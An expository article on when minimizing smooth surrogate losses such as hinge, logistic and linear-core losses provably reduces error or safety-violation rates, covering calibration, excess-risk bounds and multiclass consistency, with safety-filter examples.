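# When minimizing a smooth surrogate loss reduces real safety violations

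## Why is a violation count replaced by a smooth loss, and what could go wrong?

Developers train a machine-learning model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine what it does. They pick a loss, which measures how badly the model did on a set of examples, and change the parameters in small steps that lower the loss. The gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter, gives the direction of each step. Developers trained nearly every neural network in use today with this procedure, called gradient descent.

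Safety goals rarely come in a form that suits gradient descent. A chatbot operator who wants fewer harmful answers would naturally count them, but a count changes only in whole-number steps, so it provides no useful gradient. Developers therefore train on a continuous surrogate loss and expect the count to fall as well. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes this expectation as a hope. Since the early 2000s, researchers have done a fair amount of mathematical work to determine when it is justified.

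### The missing gradient

A violation is an output or decision that breaks a stated safety requirement. Let g be a function that scores each case, where a score above zero means a violation. For a warehouse robot with a speed limit, g could be its speed minus the limit. The 0-1 indicator, I(g > 0), equals 1 on a violation and 0 otherwise. Its average over a test set is the share of cases that are violations. Its expected value over randomly drawn cases is the violation rate, the probability that g is above zero.

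Suppose the limit is 1 metre per second and the robot takes a corner at 1.30. If a small change in one parameter lowers its speed to 1.29, g falls from 0.30 to 0.29, but the indicator stays at 1. The indicator has zero slope at every speed except exactly 1, where it jumps and has no slope. Adding up a thousand such cases doesn't help, because the total is also flat nearly everywhere, with a jump wherever some case crosses the limit. *Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections* (Gomez, Wang and Tang, 2026) describes the result as "gradients of zero almost everywhere". Gradient descent therefore stays stuck wherever it started, as the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) points out.

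The violation rate over the whole population of cases can have a nonzero slope even when the slope for each sampled case is zero. For example, suppose x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a violation occurs when x exceeds a parameter θ. The violation rate is 1 − θ, so its slope is −1 and raising θ reduces violations. But for any particular x, the violation indicator is a step function of θ, with slope zero everywhere except at the jump, so averaging the slopes across samples gives zero. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) states that the derivative and the average can be swapped only if the quantity being averaged is continuous in the parameters, which a step function is not.

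Searching directly for the parameters with the lowest count, without gradients, is NP-hard even for linear rules (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*), which means that no known method solves the problem efficiently in general. In *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates*, Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin (2014) mention some efficient algorithms but call the assumptions about the data that these require unrealistic. For a linear model, a surrogate that is convex (bowl-shaped) in the model's score avoids both the missing gradient and the intractable search, since it has a slope to follow and no local minima worse than the global minimum. With a neural network, the surrogate still provides a slope, but those local minima return.

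### Detectors and systems

People use the word "violation" for two rather different things, and a theorem about one does not automatically hold for the other.

In the detector problem, a model labels outputs as safe or unsafe, and a violation is a wrong label, either a miss (an unsafe output labeled safe) or a false alarm (a safe output labeled unsafe). In the system problem, a model produces outputs, and a violation is an output for which g is above zero.

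Both the system problem and the detector problem appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Fable 5.1. For the system problem, Anthropic put harmful requests to the model in seven languages and measured how often its response did not facilitate the harm. The harmless share was 94.67% through the programming interface with no standing instructions, and 99.53% on the consumer site, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. The violation rates were therefore 5.33% and 0.47%. The detector problem arises in the separate classifiers that Anthropic runs around the model to block risky cybersecurity requests. Anthropic accepts that these will go on blocking some benign requests. The two violation rates exclude these classifiers.

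Even a plain count depends on how someone defines g. Anthropic deliberately graded conservatively, so the violations include many responses that discouraged drug use but gave procedural detail. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* also reports safety through automated policy evaluations, with a change of +0.10% on text relative to the previous model, but none of these figures is a training loss.

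Unlike a detector, a system can reach zero violations by refusing everything. Anthropic's consumer site had a lower violation rate than its programming interface, but it refused 0.34% of benign requests, compared with 0% through the interface. The difference is small, but such refusals are why developers have to weigh the violation rate against usefulness. One way is to use a rate constraint, which limits how often the model makes a given kind of decision or violation. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, point out that these limits are themselves built from indicators, so the constraint has the same missing gradient. They warn that a smooth replacement may over-constrain the model or fail to enforce the original limit.

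### Five surrogates

Most of the theory concerns detectors. Each case has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and the detector computes a score f(x) whose sign is its decision. The margin m = y·f(x) varies continuously. It is positive when the decision is right, and larger when the detector is more confident. If a score of exactly zero counts as an error, as it does for Mahdavi and colleagues, the 0-1 loss is I(m ≤ 0). For a system, −g can stand in for the margin.

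| Loss | Formula | Value at m = 0 | Value at m = −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 indicator | I(m ≤ 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 9 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + exp(−m)) | 0.69 | 8.0 |
| Exponential | exp(−m) | 1 | 2,981 |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | 1 | 81 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + exp(m)) | 0.5 | 0.9997 |

The hinge loss is used in support vector machines, the logistic loss in logistic regression, the exponential loss in AdaBoost (a method that combines many weak classifiers), and the squared loss in least squares. Unlike the other three, the squared loss rises again beyond m = 1, so it penalizes confident correct answers. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) uses a sigmoid with an added shift, and the table gives the version with a shift of zero. Formulas in other papers may differ in sign. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (Mao,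 Mohri and Zhong, 2024) and *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) both write their losses in terms of −m.

The hinge, exponential and squared losses are dominating surrogates, meaning that they never drop below the indicator. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of the statistical theory, explains that the average surrogate loss is therefore an upper bound on the error rate. The logistic loss with the natural logarithm narrowly fails to dominate the indicator, falling as low as 0.69 where the indicator is 1. *From Dependence to Causation* fixes this by taking the logarithm to base 2. Doubling the sigmoid loss also makes it a dominating surrogate.

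Unlike the other four losses, the sigmoid is not convex. The others keep growing as a case gets more wrong, while the sigmoid levels off near 1, much as the indicator does. It therefore approximates the count more closely, but it is also nearly flat where the count is flat, which makes it harder to train on. At m = −8 its slope is about 0.0003, so gradient descent barely moves the cases that are most wrong.

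### The best achievable rule

Even the best detector often can't avoid every error. A nurse and someone planning a poisoning may send the same question about lethal doses, and whichever label the detector gives that text, it will be wrong about one of them. Write η(x) for the probability that a case that looks like x is unsafe. The Bayes rule flags x when η(x) is above one half and passes it otherwise, so its chance of error at x is the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x). No rule has a lower chance of error at any x, so none has a lower average error. That average error is the Bayes risk, which *A Conjugate Property between Loss Functions and Uncertainty Sets in Classification Problems* (2012) defines as the minimum expected 0-1 loss over all measurable functions, which in practice means any rule one could write down.

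The Bayes rule for the 0-1 loss weights misses and false alarms equally, so an output with a 30% chance of being unsafe goes through. A developer who thinks misses are worse has to weight them more heavily, which lowers the threshold for blocking an output.

The excess risk of a rule f is its expected loss minus the lowest achievable expected loss. The 0-1 excess risk is R(f) − R*, where R(f) is the error rate and R* is the Bayes risk. The surrogate excess risk is R_φ(f) − R_φ*, where R_φ(f) is the expected surrogate loss and R_φ* is its lowest possible value. Training aims to reduce the surrogate excess risk, but the operator cares about the 0-1 excess risk.

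Training is also limited to a model class, the set of rules that a given design can express as its parameters vary, such as all linear scores of some list of features. Mao and colleagues therefore split the excess into an estimation error, the gap between the trained rule and the best one in the class, and an approximation error, the gap between the best one in the class and the Bayes risk. If the Bayes risk is 4%, the best linear rule errs on 7% of cases, and the trained rule errs on 10%, the excess is six percentage points, and further training within the class can remove at most three of them.

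### When the violation rate is already smooth

In the staircase argument, the parameters and the input together determine the output. Many systems instead draw their output at random, as a language model does when it samples its next word. The parameters then set probabilities, and a small change in them changes the probability of a violation by a small amount. For example, if a model has one safe reply and one unsafe reply, and gives the unsafe one with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), its violation rate is p. This rate is already a smooth function of θ, with slope p(1 − p), so it doesn't need smoothing.

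One can estimate the slope without differentiating the indicator I. The score-function method uses the fact that the slope of the expected value of I equals the expected value of I times the slope of the log-probability of the output. Only the probability needs a derivative, so I can have jumps. Schulman and colleagues derive this for general networks of random and deterministic steps. The review *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) calls the method general-purpose because it uses only the final value of the cost function. *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2022) gives an explicit slope formula of this kind for the probability of staying in a safe set, and their follow-up, *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023), offers a version meant to be less noisy.

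The difficulty is that the gradient estimates are noisy. In the two-reply model, a single sample gives the estimate 1 − p if the reply was unsafe and 0 if it was safe. When p is 1%, about 99% of samples give an estimate of zero, and the standard deviation of one estimate is roughly ten times the slope itself. Reducing the noise to a tenth of the slope takes about ten thousand samples. He and Wu (2026), in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, describe the same trade-off between bias and variance across current methods. Score-function estimates are unbiased but often have high variance. The Gumbel–Softmax trick replaces the discrete draw with a continuous blend, which lets gradients through but biases them, and a temperature setting trades the bias against the variance.

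So for a randomized policy a surrogate is a choice, which a developer makes for lower variance or an easier computation. The choice disappears if the developer removes the randomness, say by always taking the most probable reply, because then the staircase is back. (Schulman and colleagues also use the phrase "surrogate loss", but for something else: a function whose gradient matches the true one on average.)

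### Ten cases

Suppose a detector gets nine of ten outputs right, each with a margin of 0.1, and one wrong, with a margin of −8. There is one violation, and the surrogate, the mean logistic loss, is 1.38. Further training leaves six margins at 0.1, lowers three to −0.1, and raises the worst one to −1. The mean logistic loss falls to 0.74, but the number of violations rises to four.

The one bad case supplied 8.0 of the original total loss of 13.8. Moving it from −8 to −1 lowers the total by 6.7, although the detector still gets it wrong. Moving three other cases from just right to just wrong adds only 0.1 each. Any procedure that lowers the total will make these changes together if the model class allows it, even though they add three errors and correct none.

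The other surrogates do no better than the logistic loss. On the same ten cases, the mean hinge loss falls from 1.71 to 1.07, the squared loss from 8.83 to 1.25 and the exponential loss from 299 to 1.15. Even the sigmoid, which can't exceed 1 on any case, falls from 0.527 to 0.516. A sigmoid ten times as steep, 1/(1 + exp(10m)), moves in the right direction, from 0.34 to 0.48. But its slope at m = −8 is around 10⁻³⁴, which is effectively zero for training, like the indicator's slope.

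The upper limit from a dominating surrogate is correct here but useless. In base 2, the two detectors' mean logistic losses are 1.99 and 1.07, which limit their violation rates to 199% and 107%, but no rate can exceed 100% anyway. The natural-log mean would have to fall below 0.069 to guarantee that none of the ten was a violation. Both detectors are far above that, and even above 0.69, the mean loss of a detector that gives every output a score of exactly zero.

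All five losses are calibrated, which ties their lowest point to the Bayes rule. Yet each loss fell here while violations rose, at a distance from that lowest point. What must be true of the loss, and how low must it go, to rule out such cases?

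## When does a lower surrogate guarantee fewer errors, and by how much?

Ruling out what happened in the ten-case example requires a loss with the right shape at a margin of zero and an expected loss close enough to its minimum. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) works out what "right shape" and "close enough" mean for detectors. Tong Zhang had published a similar comparison in 2004 for convex losses that met some extra conditions, which the 2006 paper removed. In 2007 Ingo Steinwart developed more general tools that also cover problems with more than two labels.

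### One input at a time

Suppose the detector may give any score to any input, whatever scores it gives to the others. Minimizing the expected surrogate loss then breaks up into a separate small problem for each input. Let the label +1 mean unsafe, so that a positive score flags the output, and let η be the probability that an output that looks like this one is unsafe. If the detector gives it the score s, the expected surrogate loss at that input is

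C(s) = η·φ(s) + (1 − η)·φ(−s),

where φ is the surrogate loss as a function of the margin. Bartlett and colleagues call this the conditional risk. With probability η the output is unsafe and the margin is s. Otherwise it is safe and the margin is −s.

For example, take the exponential loss and an output with a 70% chance of being unsafe. The conditional risk is 0.7·exp(−s) + 0.3·exp(s), which has a minimum of 0.917 at s = 0.42. A score of 0.42 flags the output, as the Bayes rule would. To pass the output, a detector must give it a score of zero or less, and the lowest conditional risk in that range is 1, at s = 0. The wrong decision therefore raises the conditional surrogate risk by at least 0.083 above its minimum.

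A loss is classification-calibrated if, for every η other than one half, the lowest conditional risk over scores on the wrong side of zero (including zero) is strictly higher than the lowest over all scores. The definition excludes η = 1/2 because both decisions are then wrong equally often.

Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex φ is classification-calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero and its slope there is negative. To see why this condition is sufficient, note that the slope of C at s = 0 is (2η − 1)·φ′(0). If φ′(0) is negative and η is above one half, this slope is also negative, so a slightly positive score gives a lower C than zero does. Since C is convex, every negative score gives a higher C than zero does. The best score is therefore positive, which is the correct sign.

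The four convex losses from the previous section all pass the test, with slopes at zero of −1 for hinge and exponential, −1/2 for logistic and −2 for squared. The hinge loss has a kink at a margin of 1, but this doesn't affect the test, which only uses the slope at zero. The test doesn't apply to the sigmoid because it isn't convex, but Bartlett and colleagues checked directly that it meets the definition.

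If the loss has a kink at zero, even a perfectly trained detector's scores may not separate the outputs it should flag from those it shouldn't. Their example is a loss equal to exp(−2m) for margins m up to zero and exp(−m) above zero. It is strictly convex and always decreasing, and it closely resembles the exponential loss. But for any η between one third and two thirds, the conditional risk is lowest at a score of zero, so an output with a 60% chance of being unsafe gets the same score as one with a 40% chance.

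This kinked loss is also a dominating surrogate, so a loss can put an upper limit on the error rate and still have its minimum in the wrong place. Bartlett and colleagues show that any classification-calibrated loss dominates the indicator when multiplied by a large enough constant, so a calibrated loss can always be scaled to give an upper limit on the error rate.

### From surrogate excess to excess error

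Calibration ensures that the error rate approaches the Bayes risk as the surrogate excess risk approaches zero. Bartlett and colleagues proved that no weaker condition guarantees this. They defined a function, the ψ-transform, to determine how much excess error a given surrogate excess risk allows.

First, write the excess error as an average over inputs. Let t = |2η − 1|, the gap between the probabilities of the two labels. If an output has a 70% chance of being unsafe, flagging it is wrong 30% of the time and passing it is wrong 70% of the time, so the wrong decision adds 40 percentage points of error, which is t. The right decision adds nothing. Hence

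R(f) − R* = E[ 1{wrong side} · t ],

where 1{wrong side} equals 1 at inputs where the detector and the Bayes rule disagree.

Second, find the least surrogate loss that a wrong decision costs at an input with gap t. For a convex, calibrated loss the best score on the wrong side is zero, as in the exponential example, so this cost is

ψ(t) = φ(0) − H((1 + t)/2),

where H(η) is the lowest conditional risk at η.

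Third, we average over inputs to get the surrogate excess. Each input contributes at least ψ(t) if its decision is wrong and at least zero if it is right, so E[ 1{wrong side} · ψ(t) ] is at most the surrogate excess.

Fourth, apply Jensen's inequality, which holds that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Since ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0,

ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ E[ 1{wrong side} · ψ(t) ] ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ*.

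For a nonconvex loss, the quantity in the second step may not be a convex function of t. Bartlett and colleagues then define ψ as the largest convex function that never exceeds it, and the rest of the argument still holds.

To use the bound, one needs H for each loss. For the hinge loss H(η) is twice the smaller of η and 1 − η, so ψ(t) = t. For the squared loss H(η) = 4η(1 − η), so ψ(t) = t². For the exponential loss H(η) = 2√(η(1 − η)), which gives ψ(t) = 1 − √(1 − t²). For the logistic loss H(η) is the entropy of the label, −η·ln η − (1 − η)·ln(1 − η), so

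ψ(t) = ½[(1 + t)·ln(1 + t) + (1 − t)·ln(1 − t)] = t²/2 + t⁴/12 + …,

where all the later terms are positive, so ψ(t) is at least t²/2.

| Loss | ψ(t) | Surrogate excess that guarantees an excess error of at most 0.001 | Excess error still possible at a surrogate excess of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | t | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Sigmoid | t/2 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| Squared | t² | 0.000001 | 0.10 |
| Logistic | at least t²/2 | 0.0000005 | 0.14 |
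| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − t²) | 0.0000005 | 0.14 |

A developer who trains with the logistic loss and gets within 0.01 of its lowest possible value may still be 14 percentage points above the Bayes risk. To guarantee staying within a tenth of a point, the developer has to get within about 0.0000005. Doubling a loss doubles its surrogate excess, so the rows are not in the same units, and the difference between 0.000001 for the squared loss and 0.0000005 for the logistic loss means little. The difference between 0.001 for the hinge loss and 0.000001 for the squared loss matters because no fixed rescaling removes it. To halve the bound on excess error, the developer has to cut the surrogate excess to half with the hinge loss and to a quarter with the squared loss.

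Bartlett and colleagues also showed that the bound is tight. For any excess error, there is a distribution and a detector whose surrogate excess is arbitrarily close to ψ of that error. For example, suppose every output has a 50.05% chance of being unsafe, and the detector scores them all just below zero. It passes every output when it should flag them all. Its error rate is 0.001 above the Bayes risk, but its logistic loss is only about 0.0000005 above the minimum.

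In the ten-case example, the labels are definite and the lowest possible loss is zero. Both detectors had losses above ψ(1) = ln 2, the largest value ψ can take for the logistic loss, so the bound doesn't limit their error rates.

### Where the square root comes from

Inverting a ψ that grows like t² gives a square root: the excess error is at most a constant times the square root of the surrogate excess. The squared, logistic and exponential losses all behave this way, and a short calculation shows why. If unsafe is the more probable label, then near s = 0 the conditional risk is approximately a parabola,

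C(s) ≈ φ(0) + t·φ′(0)·s + ½·φ″(0)·s².

Its lowest point is at s = t·|φ′(0)|/φ″(0), where it is t²·φ′(0)²/(2φ″(0)) below φ(0). This gap is t²/2 for the logistic and exponential losses and t² for the squared loss, matching the table. As the label gets closer to 50/50, the slope at zero flattens and the best score moves toward zero, both in proportion to t. The loss saved by deciding correctly is roughly proportional to their product, so it shrinks as t², while the error saved shrinks only as t.

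Mao and colleagues proved this for convex losses with a continuous second derivative, a slope at zero that favours correct decisions, and positive curvature at zero. For small t, ψ(t) lies between two constant multiples of t², so the square-root rate is exact. They also proved it for cross-entropy with a softmax, which is the many-class version of the logistic loss and the usual choice for training neural networks.

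Frongillo and Waggoner (2021), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses*, had already proved that the rate can't be better than a square root for a wide range of decision problems. The result holds when the surrogate's gradient doesn't change too abruptly and the expected loss curves upward around some score where two decisions are equally good. The loss only has to curve there. The exponential loss, for instance, flattens out for large margins but curves near zero, so it has the square-root rate. Their proof holds one borderline score fixed and lets the label probabilities approach a toss-up between the two decisions. The decision's excess error then shrinks in proportion to the distance from the toss-up, while the surrogate excess shrinks with the square of that distance.

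Piecewise-linear losses avoid this. Under the hinge loss, the conditional risk is a straight line between s = −1 and s = 1. However small the gap t, the best score is 1 or −1, and moving there from 0 lowers the risk by t. Frongillo and Waggoner proved that every convex piecewise-linear surrogate has a linear rate, provided that minimizing it leads to the right decision. They start from the fact that, for any calibrated loss and any fixed label probabilities, the excess error is at most some constant times the surrogate excess. With a smooth loss, that constant grows without limit as the probabilities become closer to equal. For the logistic loss it is about 50 at t = 0.04 and 500 at t = 0.004. With a piecewise-linear loss, the label probabilities divide into finitely many regions, each with its own optimal score, so the largest constant found at the corners of those regions works everywhere.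 *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (2022) includes the same guarantee in a general method for building such losses.

Developers can still do as well with a smooth loss as with the hinge loss, because the total error also depends on how fast training reduces the surrogate excess, and that tends to be slower for losses with kinks. Frongillo and Waggoner note that with n training examples, the surrogate excess typically falls like 1/√n for a piecewise-linear loss and can fall like 1/n for a smooth one. The guarantee for smooth losses takes the square root of the excess, which turns 1/n into 1/√n, the same rate as for the piecewise-linear loss. Mahdavi and colleagues had found the same trade-off among smoothed versions of the hinge loss, where more smoothing made training faster but weakened the guarantee.

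### Clear-cut labels

The problems in the previous section all come from inputs whose two labels are almost equally likely. If there are no such inputs, the logistic loss also has a linear rate.

Suppose that every output's probability of being unsafe is either at most 10% or at least 90%, so that t is at least 0.8 everywhere. Because ψ is convex and starts at zero, the ratio ψ(t)/t never decreases as t grows. Each wrong decision therefore adds at least ψ(0.8)/0.8 to the surrogate excess for every unit of excess error it adds. For the logistic loss, ψ(0.8) is 0.368, so the excess error is at most 2.2 times the surrogate excess. To guarantee an excess error of at most 0.001, the developer needs to reduce the surrogate excess to about 0.00046, which is roughly nine hundred times the value the general bound requires.

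When labels are completely certain, the factor falls to 1/ln 2, or 1.44, which gives the 0.069 threshold in the ten-case example. Labels in the system problem are always certain, because once a robot has taken the corner, g determines whether it broke the speed limit. For the four convex losses, the violation rate is then at most the average surrogate loss divided by φ(0), with −g as the margin.

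Real data usually lie in between, with some toss-ups but not many. Bartlett and colleagues use a condition due to Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov, which requires the probability that η is within ε of one half, but not equal to it, to be at most a constant times ε^β. A larger β means fewer near toss-ups. Then, for losses whose ψ grows like t², the excess error is at most a constant times the surrogate excess raised to the power (1 + β)/(2 + β). This power is 1/2 (the ordinary square root) when β = 0 and 2/3 when β = 1, and it approaches 1 as β grows. The proof splits the inputs by how close η is to one half. Inputs below a threshold distance add little error because there are few of them, and the linear argument applies to the rest. The developer gets this benefit without knowing β or changing the training.

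The same excess error can therefore come with very different surrogate losses. A detector that is wrong about every output has an excess error of 0.001 if the more likely label for each output has a probability of 50.05%. A detector that is wrong about one clear-cut case in every thousand has the same excess error, but its logistic loss is at least 0.0007 above the minimum, over a thousand times the smallest possible gap for the first detector. If the outputs that matter most for safety are the obvious ones, the table is too pessimistic about them. But whether labels are clear-cut depends on the information in the detector's input, and the question about lethal doses remains ambiguous however carefully people label it.

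### Smooth losses with a linear rate

A smooth loss with a linear rate would be useful for optimization. After T steps, gradient descent on a smooth convex function is guaranteed to get within an amount proportional to 1/T of the minimum value, compared with 1/√T for a function with kinks. The theorems above rule out a linear rate only for losses that are curved at the point where the decision changes. Several earlier papers had suggested more broadly that no smooth convex loss could have a linear rate. Bartlett and colleagues had noted in 2006 that a flatter loss gives a better bound.

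Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025) found a general construction in *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*. It uses Fenchel–Young losses, each derived from a convex function Ω of the label probabilities. If Ω is negative entropy, the result is the logistic loss with two labels and cross-entropy with more.

The two-label case shows how the construction works. For a convex, calibrated loss, φ(0) equals H(½), so ψ(t) is the amount by which H drops when η moves from ½ to (1 + t)/2. For the logistic loss, H is the entropy, which has a rounded peak at ½ and drops only quadratically near it. Cao and colleagues add the Bayes error to H. The Bayes error, the smaller of η and 1 − η, has a sharp peak at ½. The sum drops by t/2 plus the drop in entropy, so ψ(t) is at least t/2, and the excess error is at most twice the surrogate excess.

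The point in H doesn't create a kink in the loss. A Fenchel–Young loss is smooth if Ω is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount, and adding another convex function to Ω can't take that away. On the side of the scores, the sharp point turns into a straight stretch. (The mathematical operation that corresponds to the addition is called infimal convolution, hence the name "convolutional Fenchel–Young loss".)

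The construction works for any decision problem with a finite number N of possible decisions. For each set of scores, it produces weights on the N decisions that sum to 1, and the surrogate excess is at least the weighted average of the decisions' excess errors. The detector takes the decision with the largest weight, which is at least 1/N, so its excess error is at most N times the surrogate excess. If a detector attaches 20 yes-or-no labels to each output and the target counts wrong labels, N is about a million, but Cao and colleagues show how to choose the weights so that the factor drops to 21. If the detector instead draws its decision at random according to the weights, its excess error, averaged over the draws, is at most the surrogate excess.

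Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, reach the same goal by writing down the loss directly. They take an ordinary smooth loss, cut it at zero, and insert a straight piece of slope −1 between margins of −1 and 1. Starting from the logistic loss, they get

- 2·ln(1 + exp(−1 − m)) + 2 for m below −1,
- −m + 1 + 2·ln 2 for m between −1 and 1,
- 2·ln(1 + exp(1 − m)) for m above 1.

In general, let Φ be an increasing convex function, such as ln(1 + exp(u)) for the logistic loss or exp(u) for the exponential loss. The loss is Φ(−1 − m)/Φ′(0) + 2 on the left, −m + 1 + Φ(0)/Φ′(0) in the middle, and Φ(1 − m)/Φ′(0) on the right. Adjacent pieces have the same value and a slope of −1 where they meet, at m = −1 and m = 1, so the loss is convex and has a continuous gradient.

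The linear rate follows from moving the score of an input with gap t from zero to 1 in the direction of the more probable label. The loss falls by 1 if that label is right and rises by 1 if it is wrong, so the expected fall is (1 + t)/2 − (1 − t)/2 = t. The best score lowers the expected loss by at least this much, so ψ(t) ≥ t, and the excess error is at most the surrogate excess, as with the hinge loss. If the straight piece runs from −τ to τ, the same argument gives ψ(t) ≥ τ·t, so a narrower straight piece gives a weaker guarantee.

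Mohri and Zhong describe their loss as structurally similar to the two-label version of Cao and colleagues' loss. When derived from the entropy, that two-label version is exactly half the logistic linear-core loss, which explains why one has a factor of 2 and the other a factor of 1. With more labels, the two losses differ. Mohri and Zhong's has a closed formula, while Cao and colleagues' requires a small minimization at each step, though with K labels and the ordinary 0-1 loss, a sorting procedure solves it in time proportional to K·ln K. Mohri and Zhong also object that the earlier method reads decisions off the scores in a non-standard way. This is true in general, but Cao and colleagues prove that for ordinary classification with the entropy, choosing the label with the highest score is enough.

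Both constructions have a drawback. With the logistic loss, the ideal score is ln(η/(1 − η)), which passes smoothly through zero at η = 1/2. With the linear-core version, the ideal score is ln(η/(1 − η)) + 1 when η > 1/2 and ln(η/(1 − η)) − 1 when η < 1/2. This score jumps from −1 to 1 at η = 1/2, so a model whose scores vary gradually with the input can only approximate it. The hinge loss has the same jump.

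Mohri and Zhong ran several experiments. In the first, a label comes up positive with probability ½ + δ, and they calculated both excesses exactly for values of δ from 0.0001 to 0.1. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the excess error rose with slope 1 for the linear-core loss and slope 0.5 for the logistic loss, as the theory predicts. Cores with τ between 0.1 and 5 all kept the slope of 1. When they shrank τ to 0.00001, the curve merged with the logistic one. No training took place, so these results confirm the algebra rather than any practical advantage. (Mohri and Zhong blame the logistic loss's slow rate on "vanishing curvature" near zero. This is the wrong way round: its curvature there is 1/4, and it is the linear core that has none.)

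Mohri and Zhong trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, after corrupting some of the labels. They made ambiguous pictures more likely to be mislabeled, as happens with human annotators. With 40% of the labels corrupted, test accuracy was 75.49% with a one-sided version of their loss, which stays linear for all margins below 1, and 72.88% with cross-entropy. The gain was about 1 point with 20% corrupted and between 2.4 and 2.7 points at the higher levels, up to 60%. They attribute it to the constant slope, which makes the optimizer less likely to bend the boundary around mislabeled pictures. This benefit is separate from the linear rate, and they didn't compare the losses on uncorrupted labels. Their largest gain was in training speed, which was 23 times that of a structured support vector machine when tagging word sequences with a large set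 of tags, because a smooth loss let them estimate the gradient from random samples of tags.

### More than two outcomes

A safety filter may have more than two options, such as sending an output, blocking it, or passing it to a human reviewer. With three options, the test at a margin of zero no longer settles whether a loss is calibrated. Khurana, Kimpara and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Conditions for Differentiable Surrogate Losses*, looked for an equally simple test that would.

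Calibration requires that scores close to optimal lead to the best decision, which matters because training only ever gets close. Indirect elicitation is a weaker condition that covers only scores that exactly minimize the expected surrogate loss. Khurana and colleagues show the difference with a filter that may abstain, where abstaining counts as a quarter of an error. Abstaining is then best when neither label has a probability above 75%. For the loss (1 − m)² + |s|, where s is the score and m the margin, the best score is zero in exactly those cases, so the filter can treat zero as "abstain". But a score of 0.001 has almost the same loss, and the filter treats it as a definite label. No other rule for turning scores into decisions works either. The failure again comes from a kink in the loss at zero, and smoothing the kink restores calibration.

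They proved that indirect elicitation is enough for calibration when a convex, differentiable loss uses a single score, under a mild condition on where the loss has its minimum. It isn't enough with two or more scores, even if the loss is also strongly convex. In their three-label counterexample, the same scores are optimal for a whole line of label probabilities, and that line just touches the border between two decisions. They therefore propose a stricter condition, strong indirect elicitation, which excludes such cases. It implies calibration for differentiable losses and is equivalent to it for those that are also strongly convex. Like indirect elicitation, it involves only the exact minimizers, so it's much easier to check than calibration.

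### The Bayes risk as a floor

Every bound in this section limits how far the error rate can be above the Bayes risk, so violations can remain even when the surrogate is at its minimum. Only better information about each output, such as who is asking and why, can lower the Bayes risk.

The developer also can't observe the surrogate excess directly. It is the surrogate loss R_φ(f), which can be measured, minus the lowest possible loss R_φ*, which depends on the unknown label probabilities. Suppose the mean logistic loss on fresh data is 0.168. If every output has a 4% chance of carrying the less likely label, then 0.168 is the lowest possible value, and the detector matches the Bayes rule. If all labels are certain, the lowest possible value is zero, and with the same loss up to 24% of the detector's decisions may be wrong.

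Even a known surrogate excess gives only an upper bound on the excess error. When the logistic excess falls from 0.005 to 0.003, the bound falls from 10 percentage points to about 7.7, but the actual excess error could still rise from 1 point to 5 without contradicting the theorem. The bound also applies to misses and false alarms combined, so it is a poor guide when violations are so rare that a detector could miss them all and still have a low error rate.

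Finally, Bartlett and colleagues assume that the detector can be any function of the input, which is why each input could be treated separately in the derivation. In a real model class, improving one output's score can worsen another's, as it did in the ten-case example.

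## What if the allowed rules exclude the best one?

Calibration treats each input separately, which assumes that the detector can give any score to any input. Real detectors lose that freedom when the model class ties inputs together or when somebody imposes a requirement on the decisions themselves. In a linear model, for example, raising the weight on a feature raises the score of every input that has the feature. A regulator might also require a filter simple enough to explain. In either case, the Bayes rule may be unavailable, and training has to trade errors on some inputs against errors on others. Minimizing the surrogate can then favor a different trade than minimizing the error count, even when both lead to the same decision on every input taken alone.

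### A consistent loss that stays wrong

Statisticians call a loss consistent if the error rate approaches the Bayes risk as the surrogate excess risk approaches zero. For the two-label losses in the previous section, consistency is equivalent to calibration. Long and Servedio (2013) showed in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification* that a consistent loss can do badly with a linear model, even on a problem that a linear model can solve perfectly.

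Their problem has several classes, like a filter that sorts outputs by type of harm. The model computes a score h_z for each class z and picks the class with the highest score. With y as the correct class, they compared

- a generalization of the loss behind the LogitBoost algorithm, −h_y + Σ_z ln(1 + exp(h_z)), which is consistent, and
- the Crammer–Singer loss, max(0, 1 − h_y + max_{z≠y} h_z), which isn't.

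The Crammer–Singer loss fails on ambiguous inputs. If three classes have probabilities 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7, the loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, so it doesn't pick out the most likely class.

Long and Servedio generated points with 100 coordinates and used a linear rule to sort them into ten classes, so a perfect linear classifier existed. They trained on 10,000 points and repeated the process five times. Average test accuracy was 87.5% with the consistent loss and 94.4% with the inconsistent one. In one run, the accuracies were 82.6% and 94.2%, respectively.

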